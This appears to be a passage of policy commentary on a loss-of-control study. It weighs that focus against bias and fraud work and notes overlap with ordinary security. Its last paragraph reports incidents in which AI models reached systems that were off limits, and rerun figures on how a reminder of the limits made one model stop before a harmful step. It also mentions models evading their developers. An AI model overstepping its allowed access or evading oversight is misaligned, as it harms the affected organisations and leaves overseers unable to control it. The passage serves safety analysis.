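Carlucci and colleagues include ordinary software faults, poor governance and standard security failures only where these could plausibly contribute to loss of control. They dropped one possible pattern because it amounted to normal software quality management. Those limits are sensible for a study of loss of control, but a company that made such a study its main safety analysis could easily neglect bias, bad medical advice or fraud. Safety teams have limited time, and a model that evades its developers may interest them more than a hiring tool that ranks women lower.

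It's hard to tell whether this is happening. Ordinary model cards hardly mention AI systems pursuing their own goals, so the subject can't be displacing much there. Such a shift is more likely at the largest developers, since the new rules on loss of control apply to them. A researcher could compare how much testing these developers devoted to bias, misuse and loss of control before and after the rules took effect. Even then, growing capabilities might explain a change better than the rules do.

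The incidents also suggest that the two kinds of work overlap. The affected organisations suffered ordinary security breaches, some through weak passwords. The simplest precautions, checking the connection and telling the models which systems were off limits, would have been ordinary too. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of reruns when Anthropic inserted a reminder of the limits immediately before a harmful step, but in only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier.
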